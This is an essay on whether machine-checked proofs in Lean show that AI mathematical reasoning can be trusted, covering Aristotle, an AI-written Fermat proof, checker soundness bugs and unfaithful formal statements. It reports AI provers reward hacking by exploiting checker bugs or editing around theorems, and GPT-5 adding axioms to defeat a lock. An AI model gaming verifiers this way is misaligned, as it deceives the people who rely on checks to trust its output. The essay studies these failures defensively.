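# Machine-checked AI mathematics as evidence for trustworthy AI reasoning

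## How a machine-checked proof can be trusted without trusting the AI

Machine-checked mathematics is written in a formal language precise enough for a computer program to test every step of every proof. These programs are called proof assistants, and many recent results in AI mathematics use one called Lean. In July 2025 the company Harmonic announced that its AI system Aristotle had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, with solutions that a computer had verified. Much larger results have followed. People cite them to argue that, even outside mathematics, one can rely on what an AI produces without relying on the AI, and some researchers want to build AI safety on the same principle. Whether they can depends on what exactly the computer verifies.

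### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language as well as a proof assistant. A user writes a statement and a proof, and Lean reports whether the proof establishes the statement. Here is a complete theorem with its proof:

```
theorem chain (A B C : Prop) (a : A) (f : A → B) (g : B → C) : C := g (f a)
```

The theorem is that if A is true, A implies B, and B implies C, then C is true. The proof is the last few characters, `g (f a)`. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as a value of that type, just as 7 is a value of the type "integer" in programming. An implication is then a function that turns proofs of one statement into proofs of another. So `f a` is a proof of B, and `g (f a)` is a proof of C. If someone had written `f (g a)`, Lean would have rejected it, because `g` needs a proof of B and `a` is a proof of A.

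Lean's kernel, a small core program, makes this decision. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checker, describes the crucial step, in which the kernel works out the type of the proof and tests whether it agrees with the statement. Tudor Achim, one of Harmonic's founders, compared this to chess in *Mathematical Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. In his comparison, a theorem is a claim that one position on the board can lead to another, a proof is a list of the moves, and the kernel checks each move against the rules.

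People rarely write long proofs in this raw form. They use tactics, commands such as "simplify this" or "split into cases", which generate the raw proof for them. An AI can choose the tactics, and tactics can be complicated and buggy. But according to Lean's language reference, these bugs do not threaten soundness, because the kernel still checks whatever the tactics produce. Computer scientists call this design the de Bruijn criterion. As the computer scientist Adam Chlipala puts it, "we can ignore the possibility of bugs during search" and rely on the small checker alone.

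Lean's *Axioms* sets out the three axioms that ordinary mathematics in Lean uses in addition to the built-in logic. Propositional extensionality makes two statements equal if each implies the other, so that one can replace the other anywhere. Quotient soundness lets mathematicians treat related objects as one. In an example from Lean's *Axioms and Computation*, numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by 7 become a single object, so 4 and 11 are equal. The axiom of choice lets mathematicians pick an element from any nonempty collection.

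Lean accepts axioms without proof, so a contradictory axiom would make it possible to prove anything. The *Axioms* chapter declares a false statement as an axiom and derives 2 = 5 on the next line. Lean therefore tracks which axioms each theorem uses, and one command prints the list. (The little theorem above uses none.) If `sorryAx` appears in the list, the theorem depends on a step that somebody left unproved with the placeholder `sorry`.

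Most proofs build on Mathlib, the shared library of definitions and theorems, instead of starting from the axioms. Rothgang, in *Introduction to Mathlib*, counted 285,000 theorems, 135,000 definitions and 770 contributors. A new proof can cite any of these theorems, much as a program calls a function that someone else wrote.

### Searching is hard, checking is easy

Checking a proof is a fixed procedure whose only inputs are the statement, the proof, and the definitions and theorems they use. The result therefore doesn't depend on whether a person or a language model wrote the proof, or on how much guesswork, luck or computing power it took to find.

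The check is also fast. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, a public benchmark, runs proof checkers on the whole of Mathlib, which is 112 million lines long in the low-level format that kernels read. The official kernel checks it in 34 minutes, and the fastest alternative takes 63 seconds.

Fermat's Last Theorem shows how lopsided this can get. It states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n above 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages. Reading it was hard going even for experts: two months into the review of his 1993 version, a question from a reviewer exposed a gap that took Wiles about a year to get around. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced a complete proof in Lean. Dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude had written it in 11 days. It has 13 million lines, more than five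 times the size of Mathlib, and passes through 29,500 intermediate theorems. The statement, by contrast, fits on one line of Lean:

```
∀ n ≥ 3, ∀ a b c : ℕ, a ≠ 0 → b ≠ 0 → c ≠ 0 → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

A person who wants to know what the agents proved only has to read and understand that line, not all 13 million. Anthropic also ran comparator, a Lean tool that checks an untrusted proof against a trusted party's statement, and confirmed that the theorem matched the version already in Mathlib.

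In Anthropic's early attempts to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a day-by-day account of the run that succeeded, describes one agent planning a proof around a false claim about modular functions until another agent pointed out the mistake. Agents that reviewed statements before work began on them caught several that were false. Humans wrote no mathematics, and no Lean apart from the one-line goal. These mistakes give plenty of reason to doubt the agents' judgment, but the correctness of the result depends on the kernel, not on that judgment.

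Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a human project to formalize the same theorem, was able to check the proof without relying on Anthropic's word. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he compiled the code himself and ran the standard checking tool. He then inspected the roughly 100 lines that were neither definitions nor proofs, in case the agents had found a way to cheat, and concluded that a hack was extremely unlikely. One person can do these checks with a large computer, although on a 96-core machine the proof takes nearly twenty times as long to compile as Mathlib.

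### How Aristotle works

Aristotle divides the labour in the same way, with an unreliable search in front and a strict check behind. Achim, Best, Der and colleagues (2025), in *Aristotle*, Harmonic's technical report, describe the version that took on the 2025 IMO. Harmonic's staff translated each problem into Lean by hand, and where a problem asked for an unknown value a language model suggested candidate answers. From there the system worked as follows:

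1. A language model writes an informal proof, in ordinary mathematical prose.
2. The model reorganizes that proof into lemmas, which are small intermediate claims, each with a very short proof of its own.
3. The model translates the statement of each lemma into Lean. This is autoformalization.
4. Lean processes the translations, and the model receives the error messages and corrects its work.
5. A search program tries to prove the lemmas in Lean, and then the theorem. At each point a large model reads what is left to prove and proposes the next tactics. The same model also estimates how promising each position is.
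6. If the theorem is still unproved, the model gets its list of lemmas back with the proved ones marked. It keeps those, adds new ones, and the process repeats.
7. Between rounds, Harmonic retrains the model on the records of its own attempts at that very problem.

The search in step 5 resembles that of a program for a two-player game, which needs only one good move at each turn but an answer to every possible reply. A goal needs only one successful step, but that step may break it into several smaller goals, such as the separate cases of a proof, and all of them must be proved. So the program picks the step that looks best and then works on whichever resulting goal looks hardest, to find out early if the step is a dead end. It can also try to disprove a goal, which helps rule out false lemmas.

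There are many of those. Achim said on the podcast that the informal part makes "enormous quantities of mistakes", and that its proposals need not be correct or even translatable into Lean. They only need to contain, somewhere, enough good lemmas for the search to finish the job. When it does, Harmonic writes the result out as a self-contained file, runs Lean on it from the start and looks at which axioms it used. A problem with a remaining `sorry` does not count as solved. (Native evaluation, a shortcut in which compiled code settles a proof step, adds the compiler to the things one has to trust; Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) used it to get a bogus proof past Lean, though the list of axioms gave the shortcut away.)

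For geometry, Harmonic built a separate solver that works outside Lean. It is based on Yuclid, a fast program that derives consequences from a diagram by fixed rules and algebra. This seems to conflict with Harmonic's July 2025 announcement, *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad*, which says that Lean verified every solution. The technical report is more precise in treating geometry as a separate case that still requires a machine-verified solution, although it also describes Harmonic's public repository as holding Lean proofs of all five problems.

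Aristotle solved Problems 1 to 5, a result equivalent to a gold medal. It failed on Problem 6, as did the other AI systems that reached gold level. Harmonic used a model with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), ran many copies of the lemma process in parallel, and gave individual copies several rounds of feedback.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the same level at the same contest with proofs in natural language, which human judges graded. So solving the problems did not require formal proof, and the results give no reason to think that it made Aristotle better at mathematics. But someone with the right expertise had to check the OpenAI and DeepMind proofs line by line, whereas checking Aristotle's Lean proofs meant reading the problem statements and running a program.

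### The error in Problem 4

One of the five solutions shows how the check handles a bad argument. Problem 4 concerns an infinite sequence of positive integers in which each term is the sum of the previous term's three largest proper divisors (divisors other than the number itself). Contestants had to find every possible first term. For example, if the first term is 72, the next is 36 + 24 + 18 = 78. The three largest proper divisors of 78 are 39, 26 and 13, which also add up to 78, so every later term is 78.

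Aristotle's informal draft considered a case in which one term is smaller than the term before. It concluded that the sequence "becomes strictly decreasing" from then on, and that an infinite sequence of positive integers can only do this if it eventually becomes constant. Achim and colleagues explain that the draft used "decreasing" in three senses. The first is that a sequence goes down at one point, which implies nothing about the next step. The second is that it is weakly decreasing, meaning it never goes up but can stay level. An infinite sequence of positive integers that is weakly decreasing must eventually become constant. The third is that it is strictly decreasing, meaning it goes down at every step and so never becomes constant. Positive integers cannot do this forever. The draft moved from the first sense to the third, then drew the conclusion that follows from the second.

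A tired grader could miss this, because the sentence sounds right and the overall strategy is sound. In Lean the three meanings are three different formulas:

- for one particular n, a(n+1) < a(n)
- for all n, a(n+1) ≤ a(n)
- for all n, a(n+1) < a(n)

A proof of one statement has the wrong type where the argument needs a proof of another, so the kernel rejects it. During formalization, Aristotle repaired this error and some related ones, keeping the draft's main idea and filling in the missing logic. Harmonic chose this example, and a single case doesn't show how often such repairs succeed. But a failed repair doesn't compromise correctness, because it produces no proof.

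### Harmonic's case for formal proof

Harmonic's announcement starts with what the company calls the verification problem. As AI produces more text and code, its users shift from creating to checking, and engineers spend less time writing code and more time confirming that the AI's code is right. The problem is worse for proofs. Achim and colleagues argue that verifying a complicated proof in natural language can be almost as hard for a person as creating it, and a proof as long as the Fermat proof is not feasible for people to check by reading. Vlad Tenev, Harmonic's other founder, said on the podcast that Lean removes the need for manual verification, provided that the kernel has no bugs and the statement is set up correctly.

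Lean is also useful for training. Reinforcement learning improves a model by rewarding its successes, so it needs a way to recognize them. Lean checks proofs quickly and reliably, so no person has to grade them. Harmonic's model searches for proofs of a large collection of statements. A filter then removes the trivial proofs, and the model trains on the rest.

Writing a proof in Lean took far longer than writing it for a journal, which was the traditional objection to doing so. That objection is now much weaker. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, remarks that people no longer need to write Lean themselves, any more than they need to write Python.

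A better objection is that mathematicians want more from a proof than correctness. Buzzard was already 99.9% sure that Wiles's proof is right, and he thinks the Fermat formalization adds nothing to the mathematics. In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding it.

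### Correct output, reliable reasoning, safe model

When people cite Aristotle as evidence for trustworthy AI, they may mean that its output is correct, that the model reasons reliably, or that the model is safe. A checked proof establishes that the output is correct, but only if the formal theorem means what it is intended to mean. Lean's guide to validating proofs separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, and the kernel checks only whether the proof is valid.

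A machine-checked proof does not establish that the AI that wrote it reasons reliably. If one system gets nine drafts in ten right, another gets one in a thousand right, and only drafts that pass Lean are released, the released proofs are equally correct. The weaker system merely needs more attempts. Without Lean, for example on a question about history or a medical diagnosis, the weaker system's user gets the raw drafts. Harmonic blurs the distinction between model and checker in *How Aristotle Achieved its IMO Gold Medal-Level Performance*, where it promises to demonstrate "the reliability of Aristotle's reasoning". That is a fair description of the model and the checker together, but not of the model alone, whose informal reasoning is wrong much of the time by Achim's own account. In its account of the Fermat run, Anthropic distinguished Claude's reasoning from the checked proof. It published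 long passages of the reasoning next to the proof, with a warning that it had not verified the mathematics in those passages.

A Lean proof gives no information about whether the model that wrote it is safe. Safety depends on what the model does across all the situations it ends up in, such as whether it deceives its users or misuses the access they give it. Lean's guide puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately misleading ones, and recommends checks that should hold up against either. The method is attractive because it doesn't require trusting the model. But a hostile model could have written the same valid proof, so a passed check cannot count as evidence of good character.

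If people only ever act on checked output, the model's character arguably stops mattering. Harmonic's founders hope for a superintelligence that people could trust for roughly this reason. The argument holds to the extent that people can state what they want from the AI as a theorem and the checker is sound.

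## What must be trusted in the proof checker

How strictly Lean users need to check a proof depends on who wrote it. An honest author wants a valid proof, but the author or their tools may make mistakes. A malicious author may exploit bugs in Lean or mislead people about what the proof establishes. Lean's guide to validating proofs describes four levels of checking and recommends the strictest for proofs it treats as malicious, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs.

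### Four levels of checking

At the first level, the user looks for a pair of blue check marks next to the theorem in the editor. The marks mean that Lean could interpret the statement and that the kernel accepted a proof of it. This rules out a gap in that proof and harm from accidental bugs in tactics. But most proofs cite other theorems, and the marks appear even if one of those has a gap, so the user must still trust everything the theorem builds on.

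Listing the axioms a proof depends on reveals any unfinished step or added assumption in the chain of results behind it. The reader must still trust whoever wrote the imported libraries, because Lean lets a library run its own programs while a proof is being built. These programs provide custom notation and tactics, but a malicious program can add a theorem that the kernel never checked.

A tool called lean4checker catches the simpler tricks of this kind. It reads the proofs from the files in which Lean stored them and runs them through the kernel again, which also catches bugs in Lean's record of what the kernel has checked. However, it trusts the format of those files, and an attacker could forge them. A worse problem is that the library's programs have already run on the user's computer by the time lean4checker runs. If one of them took control of the machine, no later check on that machine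 can be relied on.

Comparator checks proofs from untrusted sources. A trusted party writes a challenge file, which contains the theorem statement with a `sorry` in place of the proof, and the untrusted party supplies a solution file. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps hostile code away from the rest of the machine. It then exports the proof as plain data and checks that data outside the sandbox. The solution's statement must exactly match the challenge's, including every definition the statement depends on. The proof must use only the permitted axioms, and every kernel the user has chosen must accept it. For proofs that may be malicious, the guide recommends running several independently written kernels.

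Users must still trust Lean's logic, comparator's own code, the sandbox, and the person who wrote the challenge, and they must assume that no proof can exploit bugs in all the kernels at once. The guide describes such precautions as necessary only in high-risk situations, and gives "unaligned AI" as one example.

### Aristotle's use of native evaluation

Two of Aristotle's five solutions fall short at the second level. Harmonic published its IMO proofs on 28 July 2025, and Lean users discussed them in Meiburg's *Harmonic* (2025), a thread on the Lean community's Zulip chat server. The next day, Martin Dvořák pointed out that the proof of Problem 3 and both proofs of Problem 4 depended on an axiom beyond the standard three. The extra axiom came from native evaluation.

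The kernel can do calculations itself, but it is slow and cannot unfold some kinds of recursive definition. With native evaluation, Lean compiles the calculation into an ordinary program, runs it, and takes the answer as an axiom, without the kernel checking it. The trusted base then also includes the compiler and every piece of fast code that a library substitutes for a mathematical definition. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) point out in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that known bugs in this machinery have produced proofs of false statements. The bogus Fermat proof from Trail of Bits relied on a text-handling function whose compiled version disagreed with its definition. Lean's developers fixed part of the problem within about three hours of the report and the rest within five days. Independent checkers can't check proofs that use native evaluation, because they don't have the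 compiler.

The calculations in Aristotle's proofs were tiny. Alex Meiburg, who works at Harmonic, counted one in Problem 3, four in the first proof of Problem 4 and eleven in the second. The one in Problem 3 confirms that 8 is divisible by 2 exactly three times. Another confirms that the set {1, 2, 3} has at least three elements, which the kernel could easily have done. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, reviewed the calculations and found them correct, but called it "not reassuring" that two of them triggered runtime errors and relied on the default values Lean returns when that happens.

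Tudor Achim replied that native evaluation is a powerful feature in which Harmonic rarely finds errors. He added that Harmonic could switch it off with little loss of performance if an application needed a smaller trusted base. This didn't satisfy Joseph Myers, who has formalized several IMO problems for Mathlib. He argued that a proof that a person has to review is an informal solution, however much of it is in Lean.

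Myers has the better argument. Nobody in the thread doubted that the two theorems were true, but they were confident partly because Morrison had looked, and a formal proof is meant to make that unnecessary. Achim's reply does show that the defect is easy to avoid. The case for native evaluation is stronger when the goal is reliable software, because anyone who wants a guarantee about running code has to trust a compiler anyway, as GasStationManager noted in *A more robust RL pipeline?* (2025), another Zulip thread.

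### The soundness bugs of 2026

A proof that avoids native evaluation still relies on the kernel. In 2026, people began using AI to look for soundness bugs in kernels. A search with Claude Opus 4.6 in March found seven proofs of a falsehood in Rocq, an older proof assistant, and two in nanoda, an independently written checker for Lean proofs. It found none in Lean's official kernel.

The official kernel had a soundness bug too. Patrick Hulin found it in July with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers released a fix on 22 July. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attacker could exploit the bug only by running a hostile program in the same process as the kernel. Comparator doesn't allow that, so its users were safe.

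On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture states that every positive integer eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof contained no `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and Lean's kernel accepted it. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a falsehood and reported the bug, a missing check in how the kernel handles one complicated kind of definition. The developers had a fix ready an hour later, according to their postmortem, which is quoted at length in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. They released the fix the same day. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that the bug was exploitable even through comparator.

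Kumar's disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, which was more surprising because nanoda did make the check that the official kernel had missed. That version had an unrelated fault, which nanoda's developers had only just repaired. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of that fault. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that models had recently become strong enough to find bugs like this one.

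The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), released on 10 August, lists twelve kernel changes. Five of them fix soundness bugs, including the two from July. Of these five bugs, two affected people who used comparator with only the official kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) reports that the kernel was tightened again on 21 August.

Both July bugs required a program to feed the kernel something that ordinary Lean code would not produce, so they are weak evidence against the mathematics that honest people have formalized. They matter more for AI-generated proofs, because an AI can write such a program, and fast repairs help only after someone has noticed the problem.

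### Why more checkers help less against an adversary

Lean's developers responded partly by investing in other checkers. The Lean Kernel Arena had five checkers in February 2026 (Breitner, 2026) and 36 entries by late November, some of them variants of the same program. The entries are written in a range of languages, including COBOL. The arena tests them on 97 invalid proofs. The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean (a checker written in Lean itself) rejected all 97. Two newer kernels, con-leche and con-ron, each rejected 94 and declined to give a verdict on the other three. All five of these checkers now come with Lean. These are good results, but the tests cover only faults that somebody has already thought of.

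Con-leche and con-ron are verified kernels, which means that their developers have proved things about the checker's own code. The idea predates the 2026 bugs. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports a proof of correctness for parts of lean4lean, and the work exposed a soundness bug. But partial verification can leave bugs in the unverified code, as it did with the Collatz bug. Lean4lean's treatment of the definitions involved was copied from the official kernel, so it had the same bug. This was one of the last areas still awaiting verification, according to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a September 2026 post by two formal-methods practitioners, Max and Thomas. Even a fully verified kernel depends on a correct description of Lean's logic and on the program that checked the verification.

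Running several kernels is very effective against accidental errors. If two kernels each miss one bad proof in a thousand, and their faults are unrelated, both will miss the same bad proof about one time in a million. A third such kernel lowers the rate to about one in a billion.

This calculation assumes that bad proofs turn up at random. An adversary can instead study the checkers, find one fault in each, and write a single proof that exploits all of them. That proof triggers the faults every time, however rarely an ordinary mistake would. Kumar's disproof exploited two checkers in this way. Adding Lean4lean as a third would not have helped, since it shared a fault with the first.

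More kernels still make an attack harder, because the attacker needs a fault in every one of them at the same time, and the faults have to work together in one proof. The developers' postmortem concluded that independent checking still works if users keep every checker up to date. That seems right for now, but the protection depends on new bugs being hard to find, and AI is making them easier to find.

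### Checkers as training targets

An AI can learn to exploit flaws in a proof checker even if nobody asks it to. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a prover with a reward of 1 for each proof that Lean accepted and 0 for anything else. A fake proof that gets past Lean therefore gets the same reward as a real one. Training then makes similar fakes more likely, and the developers can't tell this from the rising score alone.

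Some of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's proofs seem to have passed Lean only because of a bug. The project's small model, with 7 billion parameters, solved 13 university-level competition problems that its 671-billion-parameter model could not. The DeepSeek team noticed that the small model often used an unusual technique involving the sizes of sets, and reported this as skill discovery. Lean users then found that at least three of the project's proofs were invalid, including two of the small model's competition solutions. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, explained that the technique could trigger a bug in the version of Lean that the team was using. The bug was in Lean's front end, which processes a proof before it reaches the kernel. It made Lean drop the theorem without reporting an error, so the kernel never checked it.

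Listing the axioms would have exposed the problem, because Lean would have reported that the theorem didn't exist. Lean4checker alone would have missed it, since there was no stored theorem to re-check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues confirm that the three proofs are invalid and conclude that provers trained this way will exploit any loophole that raises their reward.

Wang, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, measured a similar failure. About 80 steps into training, their model's success rate suddenly shot up. Their checking software had confirmed that Lean accepted each file and that the target theorem was unchanged, but it let the model edit everything around the theorem. They wrote a stricter check, went back to step 80 and trained again with the new reward. Then they compared the two models on 1,024 training problems:

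| | Passed Lean's basic check | Also passed the stricter checks |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the flawed reward | 97.9% | 27.9% |
| Model trained on the repaired reward | 69.8% | 48.7% |

The model with the flawed reward was far worse, despite appearing far better, because it had learned to cheat at the expense of learning to prove theorems. In both this case and DeepSeek's, the weakness was in the software around the kernel.

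GasStationManager thinks that training pipelines should assume the checker has bugs, and suggests including some statements known to be false as canaries. If a model "proves" one, the developers know that the checker is broken. But discarding the models that get caught might leave only those that avoid the canaries. Jason Rute replied that a model might not attempt a plainly false statement. He thinks it is better to shrink the trusted part to a small amount of heavily inspected code. He wrote in May 2025 that, with good standards, this sort of problem would become rare unless someone found a true bug in the kernel. The bugs of July 2026 were true kernel bugs, so the case for canaries is now stronger.

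### The wager

Max and Thomas worry that such training could teach a model to defeat both Lean's kernel and its developers' monitoring. Such a model could probably fool many people as well. In their September 2026 post, they bet $256 on whether an AI will produce a false proof that fools experts for a while.

Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers who examine and discuss it on Zulip take at least 48 hours to find the flaw. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtle error in the theorem statement. Kumar's disproof would not have counted, because anyone who reviewed it, including Claude, could tell that it was cheating.

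Max's main reason is that reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat, and Lean is too useful for training for AI companies not to use it. He adds that it is unclear whether OpenAI found all the soundness bugs it has reported to Lean's developers by looking for them, or found some because a model cheated in training.

Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean tools for a living, agrees with nearly all of this. He expects more soundness bugs and expects AI to exploit them. But he thinks the Lean community would catch a fake proof within two days. An exploit has to look normal however the proof is inspected, and Lean gives users many ways to inspect it. For example, when he wrote the faulty definition from the Collatz disproof back out as ordinary source code, Lean rejected it before it reached the kernel. The proof that comparator exports is also inert data, so experts can examine it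 without running hostile code.

Thomas has the stronger case when the fault is in Lean and experts already have a reason to be suspicious, as they would with a surprising proof of a famous conjecture. A false lemma in an obscure AI-written library would get much less attention, and the bet doesn't cover it. He also admits that his analysis barely addresses mistakes in the trusted challenge file. With a mistake there, every kernel would be right to accept the proof.

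## Whether the formal statement says what people meant

A kernel cannot check whether a formal statement is faithful, that is, whether it means the same as the informal claim behind it, so people have to judge this.

### A true theorem about nothing

The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. In other words, however large a number n you choose, there is a prime p above n for which p + 2 is also prime. Here is a plausible translation into Lean, with a complete proof:

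```
theorem twin_primes : ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > n → Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2) :=
  fun n => ⟨0, fun h => absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)⟩
```

The proof is valid, with no `sorry` and no unusual axioms. The mistake is the arrow, which means "if ... then". As written, the theorem is that for every n there is a p such that, if p is greater than n, then p and p + 2 are prime. The proof picks p = 0. Zero is never greater than n, and an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false, so the theorem holds without any primes. The correct version replaces the arrow with `∧`, which means "and". If the faulty version were in comparator's challenge file, comparator would also accept the proof.

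Someone who reads Lean well would spot this quickly. Similar mistakes are much harder to see in a long statement that relies on dozens of definitions. Some of Lean's conventions also mislead people. For example, dividing a number by zero gives 0, and so does 3 − 5 in the natural numbers.

### How Harmonic stated the IMO problems

Harmonic's staff wrote the formal IMO statements themselves, but some statements contained answers that a separate AI system had proposed. Problem 3, for example, asks for the smallest constant with a certain property, and a Lean theorem has to include a specific value for it, such as 4. In the Zulip thread that Meiburg started, Joseph Myers asked whether the AI had therefore worked in "easy mode", with the answer included. Tudor Achim replied that the prover received each answer but none of the reasoning behind it.

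If the guessed answer had been wrong, the resulting theorem would have been false and the prover could not have proved it. But an answer can also be correct and empty. Problem 4 asks for all possible first terms of a sequence. "The set of all possible first terms" is correct and has a one-line proof in Lean, but a contestant would get no credit for it. So a person has to judge whether the expression in the statement counts as an answer, as the constant 4 clearly does.

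There were no official Lean statements to compare Harmonic's with. Myers believed that the IMO was ready to provide them, but the AI companies wanted the problems only in English. Bhavik Mehta noticed that the theorem statements in Harmonic's solution files differed from those in its separate statement files. Harmonic's version of Problem 4 also selected a number's largest divisors with a command that returns a default value when the list is too short, so anyone checking the statement has to work out what it means for a number with fewer than three proper divisors. Nobody in the thread found a solution that failed for these reasons, and IMO problems are short enough for many people to check.

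### Erdős Problem 124

With research problems, it can be unclear what the original informal question was. In November 2025, Boris Alexeev, a mathematician at Harmonic, used Aristotle to solve Problem 124 on a website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions.

The problem starts with a set of bases, each at least 3, such as 3, 4 and 7. For each base, you can add up distinct powers, such as 1 + 9 for base 3, and then add the results together. Erdős asked whether every sufficiently large integer is a sum of this kind if the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the total is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.

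The difficulty depends on whether 1, the zeroth power of every base, is allowed. *Open-access mathematical research insights* reproduces the website's entry, which gives both versions. In a 1996 paper, Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li excluded 1, required that the bases have no common factor, and conjectured that the answer is still yes if you also exclude any fixed number of further small powers. They proved this for the bases 3, 4 and 7. In 1997 Erdős alone posed a version that seems to allow 1, and Aristotle solved that version.

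If 1 is allowed, the problem follows from a known result called Brown's criterion. List all the powers in order, with a separate 1 for each base: 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. According to the criterion, you can make every positive integer by adding entries from such a list if it starts with 1 and no entry is more than 1 above the total of the entries before it. To check this, let x be the next entry:

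1. For each base d, the list already contains every power of d below some power dᵉ, which is at least x.
2. Those powers add up to (dᵉ − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1).
3. The fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, so the total over all the bases is at least x − 1.

So x is at most 1 more than the total, as required. Without the 1s, the totals are smaller and the argument fails.

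In Lean Zulip's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, accepted the proof as a correct solution to a problem Erdős had asked, but judged it similar in difficulty to competition problems. He said the proof appears to have no bearing on the harder version, which he speculated Erdős had in mind in 1997 but miswrote. Terence Tao, in a passage quoted on Hacker News, likewise attributed the easy solution to Erdős leaving out a key hypothesis in two of three papers.

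The Lean translation wasn't at fault here. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* reports that Alexeev described his Lean statement as faithful to a slightly stronger form of the conjecture on the website, and that Bloom agreed the formalization was correct. Erdős's published wording may not have matched the question he meant, and it took someone who knew the literature to point this out. Google DeepMind's collection of formal conjectures now lists the two versions separately.

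### When an AI writes the statement

In February 2026, Tao warned that a Lean proof can be "unsatisfactory or even worthless" if an AI generated it without supervision from a Lean expert. The proof might use extra axioms or malicious code, which comparator guards against, or the statement might contain a subtle error that makes the claim provable "on a technicality". Tao thinks such an error is a particular risk when an AI wrote the statement as well as the proof. Alexeev had already taken precautions on Erdős Problem 367 by writing the final statement by hand after using Aristotle to complete the formalization, according to Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*.

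Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, tested whether models cheat when they write the formal statement themselves. They gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 303 logic problems in English, each with premises and a conclusion. The model had to write the premises as Lean axioms and the conclusion as a theorem, then try to prove the theorem or its negation. If it could prove neither, it could answer "uncertain". A model can cheat by adding an axiom that isn't among the premises, or by distorting a premise so that the conclusion follows.

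There were four conditions:

- **Baseline:** the model wrote the axioms, theorem and proof in one pass and chose its own answer.
- **Directed:** the model was assigned an answer to prove, "true" on one attempt and "false" on another. A single faithful translation should not support both.
- **Nudged:** this was the directed condition with a hint that a literal translation might not be enough, and without the example of an admitted failure.
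- **Two-stage:** the model wrote the axioms and theorem first. The researchers then locked these, and the model wrote the proof.

The table shows how often Lean accepted a proof of a wrong answer, over three runs of each condition.

| Condition | Attempts per model | Wrong answers, GPT-5 | Wrong answers, DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 909 | 25 | 27 |
| Directed | 1,818 | 49 | 55 |
| Nudged | 1,818 | 73 | 61 |
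| Two-stage | 909 | 127 | 111 |

In the one-pass conditions, the models usually reported failure when they could not prove the assigned answer, and Kim and colleagues found no evidence of systematic gaming. They used Claude Opus 4.5 to classify 124 errors from these conditions, and it rated the translation as faithful in 95. Some of the problems had contradictory premises or a wrong answer key. The hint may have encouraged some cheating, since 17 of the 49 errors made with it involved an unfaithful translation, compared with 12 of the 75 made without it.

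Separating the two steps made the results worse. GPT-5 ignored the lock in 107 of its 909 attempts by adding an axiom during the proof stage, and more than half the time the new axiom was simply the conclusion. Comparing the two stages exposes these added axioms. DeepSeek-R1 almost never added any, but it mistranslated premises in the first stage, so the comparison showed no discrepancy. In one problem, the premise was about winning at a place and the conclusion was about winning at an event held there. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the premise as if it were about the event, although its reasoning included the remark that this "would make the theorem trivial". Comparator would catch GPT-5's extra axioms, but if the AI's translation served as the challenge file, it would not catch DeepSeek-R1's mistranslation.

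The one-pass results are mildly reassuring, but the experiment used small logic problems and 2025 models, and it did not train the models on whether Lean accepted their proofs. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and LongCat-Flash-Prover learned to exploit their checking software under that kind of training. The study also probably undercounts unfaithful translations. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and the judge missed the error.

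People can still review AI-written statements if there are few enough of them. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) describes using language models to formalize 20 research papers in economics and computation, in a project of nearly a million lines of Lean. Garg reports that errors are most common in translating statements, so each paper has a short file with only its definitions and theorem statements, which a reviewer can check without reading the proofs. However, the reviewer has to be able to read Lean, and the statements can use definitions from a shared AI-written library that the project does not ask people to validate. An error in one of those definitions can make a statement wrong even when it looks right.

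### Mistakes that proving brings to light

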